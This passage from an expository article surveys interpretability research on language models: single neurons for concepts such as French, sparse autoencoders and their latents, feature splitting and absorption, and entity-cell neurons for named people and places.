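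The researchers also chose sentences using random directions, each a random mixture of all 768 neurons, and both judges found patterns in 82% of those sets. BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close together and have something in common. The four collections occupy different regions, so the same direction picks out a different group of sentences in each. BERT's last layer doesn't apply a threshold to each neuron, which may be why its neurons were no easier to interpret than random directions.

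Some neurons in a language model may have a consistent meaning despite the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons that help predict one particular next token may not be subject to it, because they should do the same job in any kind of text. It adds that the illusion could still occur if such a neuron responded most strongly in only one kind of text.

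### Social security and French

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose properties of text and searched for neurons that detect them. They used *sparse probes*, simple classifiers that can use only a few neurons. If a probe can recognise French text from one neuron, that neuron carries most of the information needed. If the probe needs several neurons, the property may be in superposition, or it may combine simpler properties that each have a neuron. They tested over 100 properties in seven models, the largest about 100 times the size of the smallest.

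Researchers found three neurons in one layer of a language model that together represent "social security". Each neuron responded more to the phrase than to either word in other phrases, but it also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Adding up the three neurons' activity separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. For example, suppose each neuron has an activity of 5 for "social security", 8 for one other phrase that is different for each neuron, and 0 for everything else. The total is 15 for "social security" but only 8 for each of the other three phrases.

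A neuron's strongest responses may not show everything it responds to. One neuron distinguished "prime factors" almost perfectly from phrases that contained only one of the two words, yet 16 of its 20 strongest responses in ten billion tokens were to part of a German word beginning with "Schönhe".

Other neurons seemed to respond to a single kind of text, such as French or code in the programming language Go. Setting a French neuron to zero increased the average prediction error on French text by 8% in a model with about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in one with about 524,000. Doing so had almost no effect on other text. This is good evidence that both models used the neuron for French, but the larger one must have represented French in other ways too.

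The French neuron also responded to French names in text that wasn't French. Gurnee and colleagues say it is extremely hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing, because someone has to decide what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for rare exceptions. For example, a neuron they found by looking for hockey players seemed on closer inspection to respond to Canada.

Such neurons have been compared to the Jennifer Aniston neuron and to local codes in the brain, but the French neuron is closer to a gnostic unit than to a grandmother cell.

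### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie across many neurons, researchers need another way to find them. Two papers from autumn 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and the one by Bricken and colleagues, used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to describe the activity of the first. The method has four steps:

1. Run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activity *x* of one layer for each token.
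2. Pass *x* through an encoder, which turns it into the activity *f* of a new set of units called *latents*. There are usually many more latents than neurons.
3. Use a decoder to rebuild *x* from the latents, and train the autoencoder to do this accurately while keeping the latents' total activity low.
4. Label each latent by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. Another language model often writes the label.

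In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder and decoder are

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Vf* + *b*

where *W*ₑ and *V* are weights, *b* and *c* are constants, and *x̂* is the rebuilt activity. Each column of *V* is one latent's direction across the neurons. Training minimises

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ*f*ᵢ

The first term measures the error and the second penalises activity. A larger *λ* makes the latents sparser but the reconstruction less accurate.

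The two-unit code shows why the penalty helps. An autoencoder could rebuild B's pattern, (−0.5, 0.87), from one latent that lowers unit 1 and another that raises unit 2, with a total activity of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. It could also use a single latent that points in B's direction, with an activity of 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours a latent for B.

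Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents and focused on one with 4,096. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. Arabic script's share was 98% when the latent was highly active and 25% when it was barely active, so a label based on the strongest examples would have made the latent look more selective than it was.

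No neuron responded as the latent did. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English, and 27 neurons contributed substantially to the latent's direction.

The Arabic latent, like the French neuron, is closest to a gnostic unit. Other latents stand for individual things. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives the Golden Gate Bridge as an example from earlier work. A latent that responded to that bridge and no other would be a candidate for a grandmother cell. The number of latents the researcher provides partly determines whether the autoencoder has a localist code for scripts or landmarks.

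### One latent or many?

Adding latents can change which concepts have their own latent. Bricken and colleagues studied the latents that respond to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. With 512 latents, one responded to all base64 text. With 4,096, there were three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. The division of one latent into several more specific ones is called *feature splitting*.

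This is the same difficulty as deciding how many kinds of toast should have a unit, except that here the researcher chooses the number of units. Some of the splits reflect differences that affect the model's predictions, though that doesn't make three the correct number of latents for base64. For example, adjacent digits reach the model as a single token, so a digit token in base64 is unlikely to be followed by another, and the latent for digits lowers the probability the model gives to another digit.

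*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses coloured shapes to show that extra latents can also merge features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. An autoencoder with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

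The penalty on total activity favours latents for combinations such as "blue square". If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, two separate latents have a total activity of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them needs only √2, about 1.41. The smaller autoencoder is localist for colours and for shapes and represents a blue square by a pattern, whereas the larger one is localist for coloured shapes but has no latent for blue. Both describe the same activity in the same network, so neither alone shows which things the network uses as units.

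*Feature absorption* has a similar cause. Suppose one latent responds to words that begin with L and another to "London". The autoencoder can reduce the penalty by including the first-letter information in the London latent and silencing the L latent for that word. The L latent then responds to "lake" and "ladder" but not to "London", although the model may represent the first letter the same way for all three.

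*A is for Absorption* (2024) tested this with first letters and found more absorption in autoencoders that had more latents or were sparser. It also found splitting. A probe recognised words beginning with L much better from two latents than from one, but a second latent made little difference for N. The Arabic latent also seems to show absorption, because it missed several examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another latent for Arabic script responded in exactly those places.

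A latent with such gaps fails Coltheart's test of responding to all members of a category. But the gaps may come from how the autoencoder was trained, so they aren't good evidence that the language model lacks a consistent representation of the category.

### What is inside Einstein?

Researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a language model's true list of features. Leask and colleagues call such a list *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of features that don't divide into smaller ones. They tested whether autoencoders find a canonical list, using eight trained on GPT-2 and two trained on Gemma 2.

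To test whether a smaller autoencoder's latents were complete, researchers added latents from a larger one. Some made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller autoencoder already had latents for the same information. Others improved it, so the smaller autoencoder must have been missing something. For example, an autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the autoencoder with 768 had nothing similar.

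They then trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents to test whether these were mixtures of simpler ones. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

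This is strong evidence against treating the latents as indivisible, at least in the two fairly small models studied. It doesn't show that the Einstein latent responds to anyone else. The combination of parts may apply only to him even if each part applies to many people, just as a cell for Ada may receive signals from cells for white hair and a mole. The parts also accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions, so the rest may include information specific to Einstein.

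### Does the model use the latents?

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* says that latents are "not native components of the model", because researchers fit them after the model is trained. A latent is a little like the fifth output in Thomas and French's food machine, which lights a lamp that nothing inside the machine detects. But a latent corresponds to a direction in the activity of neurons that the model does use, so researchers can change the activity along that direction and see what happens.

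When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. When they held the latent at a high value, the model produced text that matched the latent's label. The autoencoder was trained only on the neurons' activity, not on how they affected the model's predictions, so these results are good evidence that the direction matters in the model's computation. They don't show that the model uses the direction as a single unit, since later parts of the model could be using several patterns that overlap with it.

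They also trained a second model from a different random start and found a latent there whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic latent. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The latents were therefore more reproducible than the neurons, though both models were trained on the same text.

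*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that changing a model's latents, called *steering*, can sometimes control its behaviour. But *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that the effects can vary with the input and the wording of the prompt, and may even be the opposite of what the researcher intended. A label based on what activates a latent therefore doesn't reliably predict what changing the latent will do.

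General scores for autoencoders are also hard to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a common test in which a classifier has to identify a property of the text, such as its language or someone's profession, from a few latents. Success suggests that those latents correspond to the property. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders still do well on this test and on a test of editing the model's behaviour when some of their parts are frozen at random values. High scores therefore don't show that an autoencoder has learned the model's own features. Evidence for a particular latent has to come from testing that latent, as it did for Arabic script.

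### Training a model to be sparse

Another approach is to train a language model whose own units are easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues first tried making the activity sparse, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This prevents superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose that four features are equally common, never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the next token is certain a quarter of the time, and three tokens are equally likely the rest of the time. The model's average error on the usual logarithmic score is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated things, so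 a polysemantic unit is not by itself proof of superposition.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) limits the connections instead, by forcing most of the model's weights to zero. The researchers looked for the smallest part of the model, or *circuit*, that could do a given simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only a circuit's units made the model much worse at the task.

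*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for an explanation of each weight. It finds one for a substantial share of the nonzero weights, but not in ordinary models. Since Plaut and McClelland locate a network's knowledge in its connections, this is closer to the evidence they ask for than a list of what activates each unit. However, the result shows how a model can store knowledge when training restricts its connections, and an ordinary model may store the same knowledge differently. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard superposition in the weights as a central obstacle to understanding how ordinary models work in general rather than on a single example.

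### Neurons for Obama and Troy

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent claim about grandmother cells in language models. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they looked among ordinary neurons for *entity cells*, which respond to one person, place or other named thing. They studied 200 well-known names in seven models and found the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B.

For each name, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They scaled each neuron's activity by its usual variation on general prompts, then chose the neuron with the highest value of

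*S* = mean² / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are taken across the prompts about that name. A neuron scores highly if its response is strong and consistent. But the score doesn't compare the response with responses to other names, so a neuron that responded equally to every American president could score as highly for Obama as one that responded only to him. For 99% of the names, the chosen neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

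Yona and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the Obama neuron by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 chosen neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. The researchers take these results as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall.

Multiplying a neuron's activity by −3 is more drastic than switching it off. Suppose that the Obama neuron contributes 1 to a signal for Obama and other neurons contribute 2. Switching it off would leave a signal of 2, which might be enough for the model to recall the facts. Multiplying its activity by −3 would leave 2 − 3 = −1, so the neuron would more than cancel the others' contribution. The result shows that the neuron has a strong and specific influence on recall, but the model might still recall the facts without it.

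In another test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the model an average pattern for names and activated one entity cell. For 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, the right answer was among its five most likely continuations, compared with 1.8% when they activated the cell for a different name. This is impressive for a single neuron, but the researchers tried nine strengths for each name, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best result. The test may therefore overstate the neuron's effect at its ordinary strength.

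The results were much weaker in models from other families. The table shows how many names passed the first test, and how many of those also passed a version of the second test that used up to five neurons.

| Model | Passed the first test, out of 200 | Also passed the second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

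In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron ranked highest for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", another for both "FBI" and its full name, and a third for "Paris" in several scripts. This kind of invariance suggests that these neurons respond to more than a particular string of letters.

Some of the other neurons may respond to a word rather than a concept. The list of 200 gives the same neuron for Troy and Helen of Troy, for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, and the researchers recorded activity at the end of the name. The "Helen of Troy" neuron could therefore be responding to the word "Troy". An experimenter could test this with a description that leaves out that word, such as "the wife of Menelaus".

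The shared neurons also mean that these 200 choices don't form a localist code for the 200 names, because one neuron can't respond most strongly to both Troy and Helen. The model also couldn't give every name it knows its own neuron in those early layers, which have about 19,000 neurons each, or 114,000 in all. Far more people and places than that have Wikipedia articles. Yona and colleagues found the clearest effects for popular names, which fits a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues describe in small networks, where the most common and important features get their own units and rarer ones share. Researchers could test whether Qwen2.5-7B follows this pattern by repeating the experiment with names chosen at random from all those the model can answer questions about, including obscure ones.
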